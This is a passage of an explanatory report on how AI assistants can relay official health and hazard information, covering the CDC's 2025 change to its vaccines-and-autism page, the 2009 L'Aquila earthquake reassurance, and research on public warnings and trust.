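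The same lag leaves out a larger share of infections when an outbreak is growing quickly. Between mid-July and late September, confirmed cases doubled about every 37 days, assuming steady growth. At that rate, infections grow by about 70% in 28 days, so a 28-day-old count would miss around two in five infections.

Deaths lag further behind because some patients in the latest count are still ill and will die later. The ratio of deaths to confirmed cases was 39% in July, but 51% for the deaths and cases that WHO added between then and November. Changes in care or testing may explain part of the difference, but the July figure was probably low partly because many patients had only recently fallen ill. An assistant that told a user in July that 39% of patients die would have given a misleading forecast, even though the count was correct. For the same reason, an early death rate is a poor standard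 for declaring other estimates false.

Lists of affected countries lag in the same way. For some time before WHO listed Kenya, anyone who said the virus had reached the country would have been ahead of the official record. A country's absence from the list doesn't prove that the virus is absent, just as a gap in an earthquake catalogue doesn't prove that no earthquake occurred. Meta's policy sensibly allowed for this lag by targeting claims that an outbreak had not reached a place with confirmed infections.

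### Reporting a position and declaring its rivals false

In April 2020, an assistant could have given three answers about airborne spread that sound alike:

- "WHO said on 28 March that the virus is not airborne."
- "The virus is not airborne."
- "The claim that the virus is airborne is misinformation."

The first statement was true and remains true of that date. The second was false, but a user who later saw new advice could easily have corrected it. The third was false and also gave the user a reason to dismiss the scientists who were right. YouTube and Facebook built their rules on the third kind of statement. Deference requires only the first kind, so AI companies can write guidelines that ask their assistants to defer without asking them to make the third kind of statement.

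An assistant therefore needs to track what the authority has said about a claim. WHO may have examined it and found it false, found no good evidence either way, or never addressed it. Only a finding that the claim is false counts as an official rejection, and WHO may later revise that finding.

An assistant can still treat some claims as settled. It can say that COVID-19 vaccines do not make people magnetic, because they contain no magnetic ingredients and half a millilitre of liquid could not hold a magnet to someone's arm anyway. That reasoning does not depend on WHO's position. The case for airborne spread in 2020 was different, because specialists had published evidence for it and WHO had not yet answered them in detail.

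When the scientists' letter appeared in early July 2020, an assistant could have written, "WHO says the virus spreads mainly through droplets at close range. This week 239 scientists argued that it also spreads through the air indoors, and WHO has not accepted this. WHO advises keeping your distance, and opening a window would also help if the scientists are right."

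## The CDC's 2025 change to its page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC stated on its page about autism and vaccines that studies had found no link between the two. That day it changed the page to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It cited no new study that had found a link. An assistant that deferred to the newest official statement would have become less accurate after the change.

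### The old page and the new one

The old page began by stating that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* (2025). The page also stated that researchers had found no link between any vaccine ingredient and autism.

On its new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not evidence-based". It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link, and that its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is investigating the causes of autism.

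The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*" stayed on the page. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quoted the asterisk's footnote, which said the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician. An assistant that retrieved only the heading would report that the CDC rejects a link, while one that retrieved the key points from the same page would report that the CDC considers a link possible.

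### Who made the change

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed the CDC to change the page, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. HHS said the new text reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The CDC cites the Data Quality Act on the page, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish.

Officials told CBS News that political appointees had made the change without input from staff. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists had been unaware of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025). This weakens the case for deferring to the page, since the main reason to trust the CDC on vaccines is that its specialists examine the evidence,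 and apparently nobody consulted them about the change.

Doctors and autism researchers objected at once. A paediatrician in Austin, Texas, wondered whether someone had hacked the website, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*. The American Academy of Pediatrics pointed to more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people (Good Morning America). Medical and patient groups jointly accused health agencies of using public resources "to spread harmful rumors" (AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups*). Some doctors concluded that the CDC as a whole could no longer be trusted (CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). But one autism researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that most of the agency's other pages on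 autism were still accurate.

### What has happened to the page since

Members of the public can ask the CDC to correct its information, and the agency aims to reply within 60 days. At least two people sent correction requests about vaccines and autism or other CDC information on 23 November 2025.

In one of them, a 24-point complaint, a toxicologist asked the CDC to take the autism page down. In May 2026, the CDC (2026) replied to the other that it was still reviewing the request, 173 days after receiving it.

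The CDC replaced only the page's footnote in late July 2026, when the White House needed Cassidy's vote for its nominee to lead the agency. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), the CDC removed the reference to the Senate agreement and wrote instead that researchers have yet to find the root causes of autism. Cassidy backed the nominee and welcomed the new footnote as a goodwill gesture, but said the rest of the page was still wrong and would frighten parents. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected to the new footnote itself, because researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are primarily genetic.

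The CDC also left in a citation to a study that its publisher had retracted in May, as NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported. The study linked early hepatitis B vaccination to three times the risk of autism in boys. According to the toxicologist's complaint, it included only 33 children with autism, nine of whom had received the vaccine early. If parents had misremembered the timing for three of those nine, the estimated risk would have fallen from about 2.8 times to about 1.7 times. The citation was still on the page in September 2026, as was the sentence about studies not ruling out a link.

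In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that HHS's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

### What the large studies found

A cohort study follows a large group of people and compares those who had a treatment with those who did not. Denmark suits such studies because its national registers record children's vaccinations and diagnoses. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) and *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) compared Danish children who had the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with those who had not. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) studied aluminium salts, which manufacturers add to some other vaccines to strengthen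 the immune response.

| Study | Children | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | 537,303 | MMR or no MMR | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) for autism |
| Hviid and colleagues | 657,461 | MMR or no MMR | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) for autism |
| Andersson and colleagues | 1,224,176 | Each extra milligram of aluminium | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) for neurodevelopmental disorders |

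A relative risk of 1 means that both groups had the same rate of diagnoses, and a figure above 1 means a higher rate among the vaccinated. None of the three results is above 1.

The figures don't show that vaccines protect against autism. Parents who notice early signs of a developmental problem may postpone vaccination, which would make the vaccinated group look slightly healthier. This bias could in principle hide a very small harmful effect, but not a large one.

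The CDC objects on its page that Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. The difference is small for MMR, since Danish children get their doses at 15 months and 4 years and American children at 12 to 15 months and 4 to 6 years. Researchers in Britain and Poland also found no link between MMR and autism. The CDC also objects that such studies may miss vulnerable subgroups, but Hviid and colleagues checked children with risk factors such as an autistic sibling and found no increase in autism after MMR among them either.

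### What "not ruled out" leaves open

A study can narrow the range of plausible risks, but it can't show that a risk is exactly zero. Hviid and colleagues narrowed the range a great deal. About 1% of the children in their study had an autism diagnosis. The top of their interval, 1.02, would raise that to 1.02%, or about one extra diagnosis for every 5,000 vaccinated children. The CDC's sentence is compatible with a risk of that size or with none, but a parent could easily read it as a warning of a much larger one.

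The same interval extends down to 0.85, so by its own reasoning, the CDC could equally have written that studies have not ruled out the possibility that MMR *prevents* autism.

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if the search would probably have found it. If MMR doubled the risk of autism, Hviid and colleagues should have found a risk ratio near 2. Their actual result was about 16 standard errors lower, a gap too wide for chance to plausibly explain. A parent could learn almost nothing from a study of 50 children that found no link.

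The CDC has a better argument about some of the other infant vaccines. It accurately quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, which found the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject" a link with autism. Researchers have studied MMR far more than most other individual vaccines, so an assistant should say that the direct evidence is strongest for MMR. But the reviewers called the evidence "inadequate" because there were too few good studies, and they had not found signs of harm. Andersson and colleagues' study of aluminium in vaccines has since added indirect evidence against a link, because the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine contains aluminium.

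The CDC treats evidence for a link more leniently than evidence against one. It dismisses the MMR cohort studies because they "cannot prove causation", yet cites the rise in both autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines since the 1980s as grounds for concern. Doctors also broadened the definition of autism and began screening more children in those years. The CDC also cites the supplementary tables of Andersson and colleagues, picking out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome in one group of children. The researchers had examined 50 conditions. At the usual 5% threshold, 50 independent tests would produce two or three "significant" results by chance, even if aluminium had no effect.

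An assistant that read the whole page would also find evidence against the key points at the top. The CDC acknowledges that official reviews found "no association" between MMR and autism "with a high strength of evidence". It describes how reviewers assessed and discounted studies that reported a link, although it claims health authorities ignored such studies.

### Why older training data can be more accurate

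A newer official figure for an asteroid or a tsunami is usually better because it rests on more observations. On 19 November, the CDC changed its wording, but the evidence on MMR and autism, which had been accumulating for more than two decades, stayed the same. The table compares a model trained on text up to mid-2025 with an assistant that relies entirely on the CDC's current page.

| Question | Model without search | Assistant relying on the CDC page |
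|---|---|---|
| Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | "No." Correct | "Studies have not ruled it out." Misleading |
| What does the CDC say about it? | "That there is no link." Out of date | "That studies have not ruled it out." Correct |

An assistant can answer whether vaccines cause autism without retrieval, but it needs retrieval to report what the CDC's page currently says. If it confuses the two questions, it may tell a parent that "the CDC confirms there is no link", and the parent will lose confidence in the whole answer after opening the page and finding that it no longer says this.

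When an official source changes its position on a question that seemed settled, an assistant should look for what prompted the change. If it always trusted its training instead, and researchers published strong evidence of a vaccine risk next year, it would be wrong for as long as people used it. The CDC cited new evidence when it changed its advice on masks in April 2020, but in November 2025 it cited a legal duty and reinterpreted older studies.

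### Answering a parent during a measles outbreak

Suppose a parent writes, "There's measles at my daughter's nursery. She's 13 months old and hasn't had her MMR yet. Could it give her autism?"

An assistant that defers to the CDC's page might reply, "According to the CDC, studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism." That reports the agency's position accurately, but it could lead the parent to delay vaccination while measles spreads through the nursery. It also omits the CDC's own summary of the MMR reviews. Choosing a different official source would help here, but the assistant would need a reason to prefer that source, and a rule of deference doesn't provide one.

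An assistant that weighs the evidence has to estimate how much the CDC's new wording should change its view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds against a link, based on the studies, are 1,000 to 1. If the CDC's specialists had reviewed the evidence and found a possible link, their statement might be 50 times more likely if the link is real than if it isn't, which would cut the odds to 20 to 1. But Kennedy had long promoted the idea of a link, and appointees made the change without the specialists, so the CDC would probably have published much the same text either way. If the text is only 1.2 times more likely when the link is real, the odds against a link are still more than 800 to 1, and the assistant would reply that MMR does not cause autism.

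That answer is right, but the parent may come across the CDC's page an hour later and wonder why the assistant didn't mention it. A reply that reports the disagreement can deal with this in advance:

"No. Studies of more than a million children have found no link between MMR and autism. You may see on the CDC's website that studies 'have not ruled out' a link. The agency added that in November 2025 without new research showing a link, and paediatricians and autism scientists reject the claim. Measles can be serious at her age, so I would call her doctor today. If she has been exposed, a dose within 72 hours may still protect her."

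The order of the sentences matters because a reply that began "Experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" would suggest that specialists are divided, when the dispute is mainly between them and the department's political leadership. The assistant also doesn't need to explain the Senate agreement or the Data Quality Act to someone who has to decide about a vaccine that day.

### How assistants have answered

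There is little published evidence on what assistants told parents after the change. In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked five chatbots health questions in February 2025, nine months before the change, and rated 49.6% of the answers problematic. The questions covered several subjects, including cancer and nutrition, and were worded to draw out bad advice. The chatbots did best on vaccines. The 49.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often they misled people about vaccines even then, and developers have since replaced the models.

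In the week after Thanksgiving's start, late November 2025, researchers ran a newer test of a different ability.

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six assistants would write health falsehoods when asked. ChatGPT and Claude never did, while the other four often complied with at least some kinds of request. But an assistant that passes this test could still repeat the CDC's new wording to a worried parent who asks a sincere question.

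A more useful test would be to ask each assistant the parent's question many times, both with and without search. If the answers were worse with search, the retrieved pages would be the likely cause.

### Trust in the CDC and belief in a link

Americans of both parties largely trusted the CDC's information about the coronavirus early in the pandemic, according to polling by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Trust in its vaccine information later declined, and the gap between the parties widened. In April 2026, fewer than half of adults were confident that the CDC could act without outside interference, and even among Democrats the share was just under half. An assistant can therefore no longer assume that writing "according to the CDC" will reassure people, even when it relays a sound figure about another disease.

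Many people were unsure about vaccines and autism before the CDC changed its page. According to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty*, 63% of adults in April 2025 had come across the claim that scientists had proven a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Under 5% were sure the claim was true, and most answered "probably true" or "probably false".

When KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults again in May 2026, 66% had heard the claim, and views on whether it was true had not changed notably. This is only weak evidence that the new wording had little effect, because KFF asks whether scientists have *proven* a link, which the CDC doesn't claim. A parent whom the CDC had persuaded that a link was possible could still answer "probably false". To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the old page or the new one.

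In the same poll, 35% of adults who use AI for health advice at least weekly thought the claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never do. The gap remained significant after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship.

This doesn't show that AI caused the belief. KFF didn't record what the assistants had told people, or whether the belief came first. Parents who already suspect vaccines may ask a chatbot because of that suspicion, or because they don't trust their doctor. Social media is another possible cause. Among people who use it weekly for health information, 37% believed the claim, compared with 16% of those who never do, and KFF does not list social media use among its controls for the AI comparison.

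A rough calculation shows how much of the gap social media could explain. Suppose that half of weekly AI users get health information from social media every week, that a fifth of people who never use AI do, and that everyone else in both groups gets none there. If AI had no effect, about 27% of the weekly users and 20% of the people who never use AI would believe the claim. Social media would then account for roughly 6 of the 15 percentage points. Something else would have to explain the rest, and the assistants' answers could be part of it.

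Weekly AI users made up 20% of adults in the poll, so even if AI had caused the entire 15-point gap, it would have added about 3 percentage points to the share of all adults who believe the claim (0.20 × 15). The belief could still affect decisions about vaccination. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 57% thought the claim was true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up to date. However, some of the parents who skipped or delayed a vaccine may have adopted the belief after making that decision.

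## The 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and research on public warnings

In March 2009 a senior Italian official said that the tremors shaking L'Aquila, a town in central Italy, posed "no danger". Six days after experts met to discuss the tremors, an earthquake killed more than 300 people there. An assistant that deferred to the official source would have repeated the reassurance. Courts later cleared the scientists who had advised the official, and much of the argument since has been about how their assessment reached the public.

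### The tremors, the prediction and the reassurance

Small earthquakes of up to about magnitude 2.5 had shaken L'Aquila for a couple of months when a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck on 30 March. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that Guido Bertolaso, who headed Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's Major Risks Committee for the next day.

Residents were also worried because a laboratory technician had publicly predicted an earthquake from measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Geologists considered the method unsound, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Officials who wanted to calm people needed to say both that the method was unsound and that its flaws were no evidence that an earthquake wouldn't happen.

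Six scientists and engineers attended the meeting, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head. Accounts of their conclusions differ. According to Physics World, they reportedly decided that a swarm of small earthquakes did not raise the risk of a large one. Science Chronicle (2016) reports that the scientists clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake. In *Statement by President Stefano Gresta on the acquittal sentence*, the president of Italy's geophysics institute wrote that the two members from the institute had repeated that the region's seismic hazard was high. Gresta was defending colleagues, but the accounts are compatible, because the experts could have thought that a large earthquake was possible at any time and that the tremors had not made it more likely.

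The public heard only the reassuring part. At a press conference after the meeting, the department and local authorities said that minor shocks did not raise the risk of a major earthquake, according to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*. De Bernardinis had recorded a television interview shortly before the meeting, so it could not have drawn on the experts' discussion that day. The split between scientists and officials was only partial, because the committee's acting president, the volcanologist Franco Barberi, also attended the press conference.

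Some made-up figures show how the statements differed. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake in L'Aquila in an ordinary week was 1 in 100,000. If the tremors didn't change that chance, an expert could correctly have said that they did not raise the risk. If they raised it a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, that statement would have been false, but the expert could still correctly have said that a destructive earthquake that week was very unlikely. "No danger" would have been false in both cases because the chance was never zero.

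The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April. It injured about 1,600 people and left some 40,000 homeless.

### The convictions and appeals

In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutors had requested. The prosecutors had argued that the reassurances persuaded people to stay at home when they would otherwise have slept outside or in safer buildings. In a written explanation, the judge criticised the defendants for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered.

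Appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and engineers in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes that sentence as suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016 (ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016)).

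Lucy Jones, a seismologist who advised USGS on reducing risk, told Physics World that the appeal verdict seemed appropriate because the scientists' analysis was technically correct and De Bernardinis had played down the risk in public. But she did not think the verdict vindicated seismologists' usual practice, and she wanted them to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

Years later, judges refused compensation to the families of seven students who died. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the judges attributed the deaths to the students' own "incautious conduct" rather than to the committee. It is hard to establish why any one person stayed indoors that night, but the ruling shows that someone who follows a mistaken reassurance may have no legal remedy.

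If a resident had been able to ask an assistant on 1 April 2009 whether it was safe to sleep at home, a better reply than "officials say there is no danger" would have been:

"Officials say these tremors don't make a large earthquake more likely. Nobody can predict or rule out a large earthquake, and L'Aquila has had three destructive ones in past centuries. If your house is old and you can easily stay in a sturdier building, doing so is a reasonable precaution."

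An assistant could have written this without doing its own seismological analysis. The text relays the official view, adds the town's history and suggests a precaution that does little harm if no earthquake comes.

### How people decide to act on a warning

Social scientists have studied for decades how people respond to warnings. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives the most detailed account. Information about a hazard may come from its sight or smell, from neighbours packing their cars, or from a warning. A person has to notice and understand this information, and forms beliefs about the threat, the possible ways to stay safe and the people giving advice. The person then makes five decisions, which the right-hand column of the table applies to an assistant during a tsunami.

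| Stage | The person's question | What an assistant can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | The current alert, its source and its time |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Whether the alert covers the user's location |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Walking inland, driving, or climbing to a high floor |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | The option that suits someone without a car |
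| Implementation | Do I have to act now? | When the first wave should arrive |

Someone who can't answer one of these questions looks for information. They work out what is missing, where to find it and whether they need it immediately, then return to the decision with whatever they found.

Few people go through every stage in order, and some will leave at once if they trust the source enough. Otherwise, each question a warning leaves unanswered delays them, and Lindell and Perry describe people who keep searching for information until it is too late to act. They also report that panic is rare and that poor decisions in disasters more often come from inadequate information than from faulty reasoning. An assistant therefore has little reason to withhold facts to keep a user calm.

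The model describes typical behaviour and doesn't predict what a given person will do. In a dissertation on warnings, Rahn points out that researchers using the model have mostly treated risk perception as a matter of thinking and neglected feelings such as fear.

### Checking a warning before acting on it

People who receive an alert almost always delay before taking their first protective action, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). They spend part of this delay talking to other people and looking for confirmation, which researchers call *milling*. Mileti and Peek (2000) explain that people judge what is happening partly by what others around them do. In Ilwaco, a resident who saw cars heading up the hill had a reason to believe the sirens.

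People typically check a warning by contacting a different source through a different channel. Lindell and Perry note that confirmation can make people more likely to follow the advice but always delays them. It can also be hard to get, because phone networks become overloaded and emergency agencies are busy with other callers. Many people therefore rely on the news and their friends instead, and they can now also ask an AI assistant.

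Few people seem to turn to a chatbot first. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of US adults said they first looked to their preferred news organisation for information about a breaking news event, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and only 1% to a chatbot (Mediaite's *Overhyped?*). The chatbot figure probably understates the role of AI after a warning, because someone checking an alert already has a first source, and many people who use a search engine now see an AI-written summary above the results. About half of US adults used chatbots by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

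A user may have little time to check a warning. If a tsunami is due in 25 minutes and the walk to high ground takes 15, the user has 10 minutes to spare. A reply that begins with the instruction to leave uses only a few seconds of that time.

Rumours also spread while people wait for confirmed information. In *Prebunking earthquake predictions on social media*, Fallou, Bossu and Cheny (2024) describe how, after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Albania in September 2019, journalists citing Greek seismologists reported a prediction of a large aftershock. Frightened residents left Tirana, causing traffic jams. The seismological centre where the researchers work now automatically posts warnings about false predictions after strong earthquakes, on average 39 minutes after the shaking. It published 410 such posts in two years, which drew about 2.2 million views, though views don't measure whether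 anyone changed their mind.

### What a warning should contain

Warning specialists generally recommend that a message contain five things:

- **Source:** who is issuing the warning.
- **Hazard:** what is happening and how it could hurt people.
- **Place:** which area is at risk, in terms that residents recognise.
- **Time:** when the danger will arrive or end, and when people should act.
- **Action:** what to do.

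Agencies often fall short of this. PreventionWeb reproduces an ammonia leak alert, written for a simulated emergency in 2025, which instructed "all persons in ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". SIP stands for "shelter in place", so residents would have needed to know the abbreviation to understand that they should stay indoors. The alert also located the danger in "sectors 7A & 7B", although it added two highways as landmarks.

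An assistant can reword such language and answer questions that a short alert leaves open. Lindell and Perry cite notices that tell people to boil their drinking water but not whether they also need boiled water for brushing teeth or making ice. An assistant can also translate warnings into other languages. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, the English-language radio warnings did not reach residents who listened to Spanish stations.

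Assistants can write poor warnings too. On the night of the July 2025 tsunami, an evacuee on Kauai might have asked at 10:55 p.m. whether it was safe to go home. A cautious but nearly useless reply would be:

"Coastal risks may still be elevated in parts of Hawaii after recent seismic activity. I suggest following your local authorities' guidance to stay safe."

It names no agency, never mentions a tsunami, gives no time and doesn't answer the question. A version with all five elements is not much longer:

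"Don't go home yet. At 10:50 p.m., Kauai's emergency management agency told evacuees not to return. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center downgraded Hawaii's tsunami warning to an advisory at 10:38, but waves and currents can still be dangerous at the shore, so keep off the beach and out of the water. Wait for the county's next update."

Some experimental evidence supports including the user's own situation and a clear action. *Enhancing public response to meteorological disaster warnings* reports that text warnings worked better when they explained why the danger mattered to the reader and what to do about it. Presenting a warning visually did not automatically improve the response.

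### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Officials may leave out uncertainty because they fear that stating it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether it does. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

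| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In this experiment, people who saw a range trusted the number slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. In four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. A range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

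In the fifth experiment, run on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Neither addition reduced trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In an earlier experiment, the word "estimated" had not made people see a number as more uncertain. To convey uncertainty about an outbreak, an assistant should therefore give a range.

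These were facts about the past and present, and nobody had to decide whether to evacuate. Applying the results to a forecast, such as the impact probability of 2024 YR4, takes some extrapolation.

A randomised trial about a COVID-19 vaccine suggests that trust may also depend on what happens later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, about 330 people read a government announcement that sounded either certain or uncertain. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After they read conflicting information, trust fell in both groups, but it was 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had read the certain version. An official who says "no danger" risks losing trust in the same way, as does an assistant that drops the caveats from an official statement.

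### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Researchers disagree about how strong this "cry wolf" effect is. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which participants decided whether to salt icy roads, using advice based on the probability of freezing. False alarms made up 64% of the recommendations to salt in one condition (29 of 45) and 68% in another (38 of 56). People in the second condition trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it. The effect was moderate. Warnings also worked better when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

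Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found more casualties in areas of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surveys rely on what people say they do, while casualty figures also depend on housing and other local conditions that a statistical model may not fully capture.

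The effect is probably real when most warnings are false. We can infer little from it about a system like ShakeAlert, where false alerts like the one in Nevada are rare, and it does not justify keeping quiet about an uncertain danger. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts a 1976 Caribbean evacuation, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism after the deadly eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, so that people don't treat an alert as a failed prediction when no disaster follows. In such cases, an assistant can explain that the danger was real but did not materialise or, as in Nevada, that the alert was an error.

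### Whether conflicting messages delay action

Lindell and Perry report that conflicting messages send people in search of more information, which takes time. Experiments mostly measure whether people say they would act instead. After a severe rainstorm in Switzerland, participants in an online experiment saw pairs of warnings that varied in consistency. They rated the less consistent pairs lower in quality and were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to them.

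*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments in which 599 residents of China saw warnings from the government and from an AI system. They trusted the government's warnings more, and matching warnings from both increased their trust and intention to act. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it, so conflicting warnings don't always make people less cautious.

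If the same holds outside an experiment, an assistant that wrongly exaggerates a danger could lead people to act even when the government's warning is milder. Wrongly playing down a danger might do less harm to users who have also seen the official warning, but many users will have asked the assistant because they haven't found one. When official sources disagree, as on the night of the false sirens in Washington, an assistant can shorten people's search for information by explaining why the sources disagree.

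### Whether people trust hazard advice from AI

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 63% to 70% of respondents at least somewhat trusted information from language models about topics including health and climate change. Regular users trusted it most. The survey asked about general information, so it doesn't show whether people would leave home at night because of a language model's answer.

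Few studies have yet examined advice about specific hazards. In *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 619 people in China warnings from AI, from experts or from both. Each source increased disaster preparedness, but the combination increased it by less than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers attribute this to information fatigue, though people may also have had little left to do after the first warning. The combination could still be more effective than either source alone, as it would be if expert warnings raised a preparedness score by 10 points, AI warnings by 8 and both together by 14.

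In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (2024), Zhao, Sun and colleagues had 441 Florida residents talk to hurricane chatbots based on GPT-4. Participants found informal chatbots friendlier and formal ones more credible. Those who found a chatbot credible were more inclined to seek and share information and to prepare, though people who already planned to prepare may also have been more likely to believe it.

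Developers often attach a general caution to their assistants' answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), these notices reduced people's trust in AI health information and their willingness to follow its advice. This reluctance helps when the advice is wrong, but it could also keep people from following a correct instruction to evacuate. *But it sounded confident* found that disclaimers only modestly affected whether people wanted a second opinion on medical advice, and that people rated a chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative.

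A specific notice may damage trust less than a general one. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* compared two banners on a page of search results. A banner about the reputation of sources lowered the average trust rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. Google's banner, which said that results were changing quickly, had no effect on trust. An assistant could write "this figure may change within the hour" instead of a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

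Agencies that use AI to write their own messages must also decide whether to disclose it. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports that disclosure increased trust in surveys in the United States and Britain, especially when a human had checked the message. But *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which readers who were told in advance that AI had written a health message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it. When readers learned this only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. An assistant that relays a warning can avoid some of this problem by making clear which words come from the agency and which are its own.

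### A link, a relayed statement and an explanation

An assistant that gives only a link answers just one of the questions in Lindell and Perry's model, where to find information. The user still has to work out whether the threat is real, whether it applies to them and what to do. A link is most useful below an answer, where users with time can use it to confirm the answer.

When an assistant relays an official statement, the user learns whether there is a threat. Naming the agency may also make the statement more credible, if people elsewhere share the Chinese participants' greater trust in government warnings. But the assistant also repeats whatever the agency leaves out. An accurate report of the L'Aquila press conference would not have mentioned that a large earthquake was possible at any time.

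An explained statement can answer the remaining questions by adding the user's location, the time available and the action to take. But it takes longer to read, and if Bian and colleagues are right about information fatigue, a long explanation could weaken the warning. In an emergency, one or two sentences of explanation after the instruction are probably enough, with more detail if the user asks.

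None of these studies directly compared the three kinds of reply. Researchers could test them by showing people a simulated tsunami alert, letting them ask an assistant about it, and randomly assigning whether the assistant replies with a link, a relayed statement or an explained one. The most informative measure would be how many seconds each person took to decide to leave.

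## Experiments on models that must choose between a document and their training

Suppose a model's training data ends on 19 February 2025, when many news stories reported NASA's estimate that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth. A user later asks about the asteroid, and the assistant retrieves a NASA page that puts the chance at 0.004%. Researchers call this contradiction between the page and the model's training a knowledge conflict. In this case the page is right, so the model would be wrong to ignore it and answer 3.1%.

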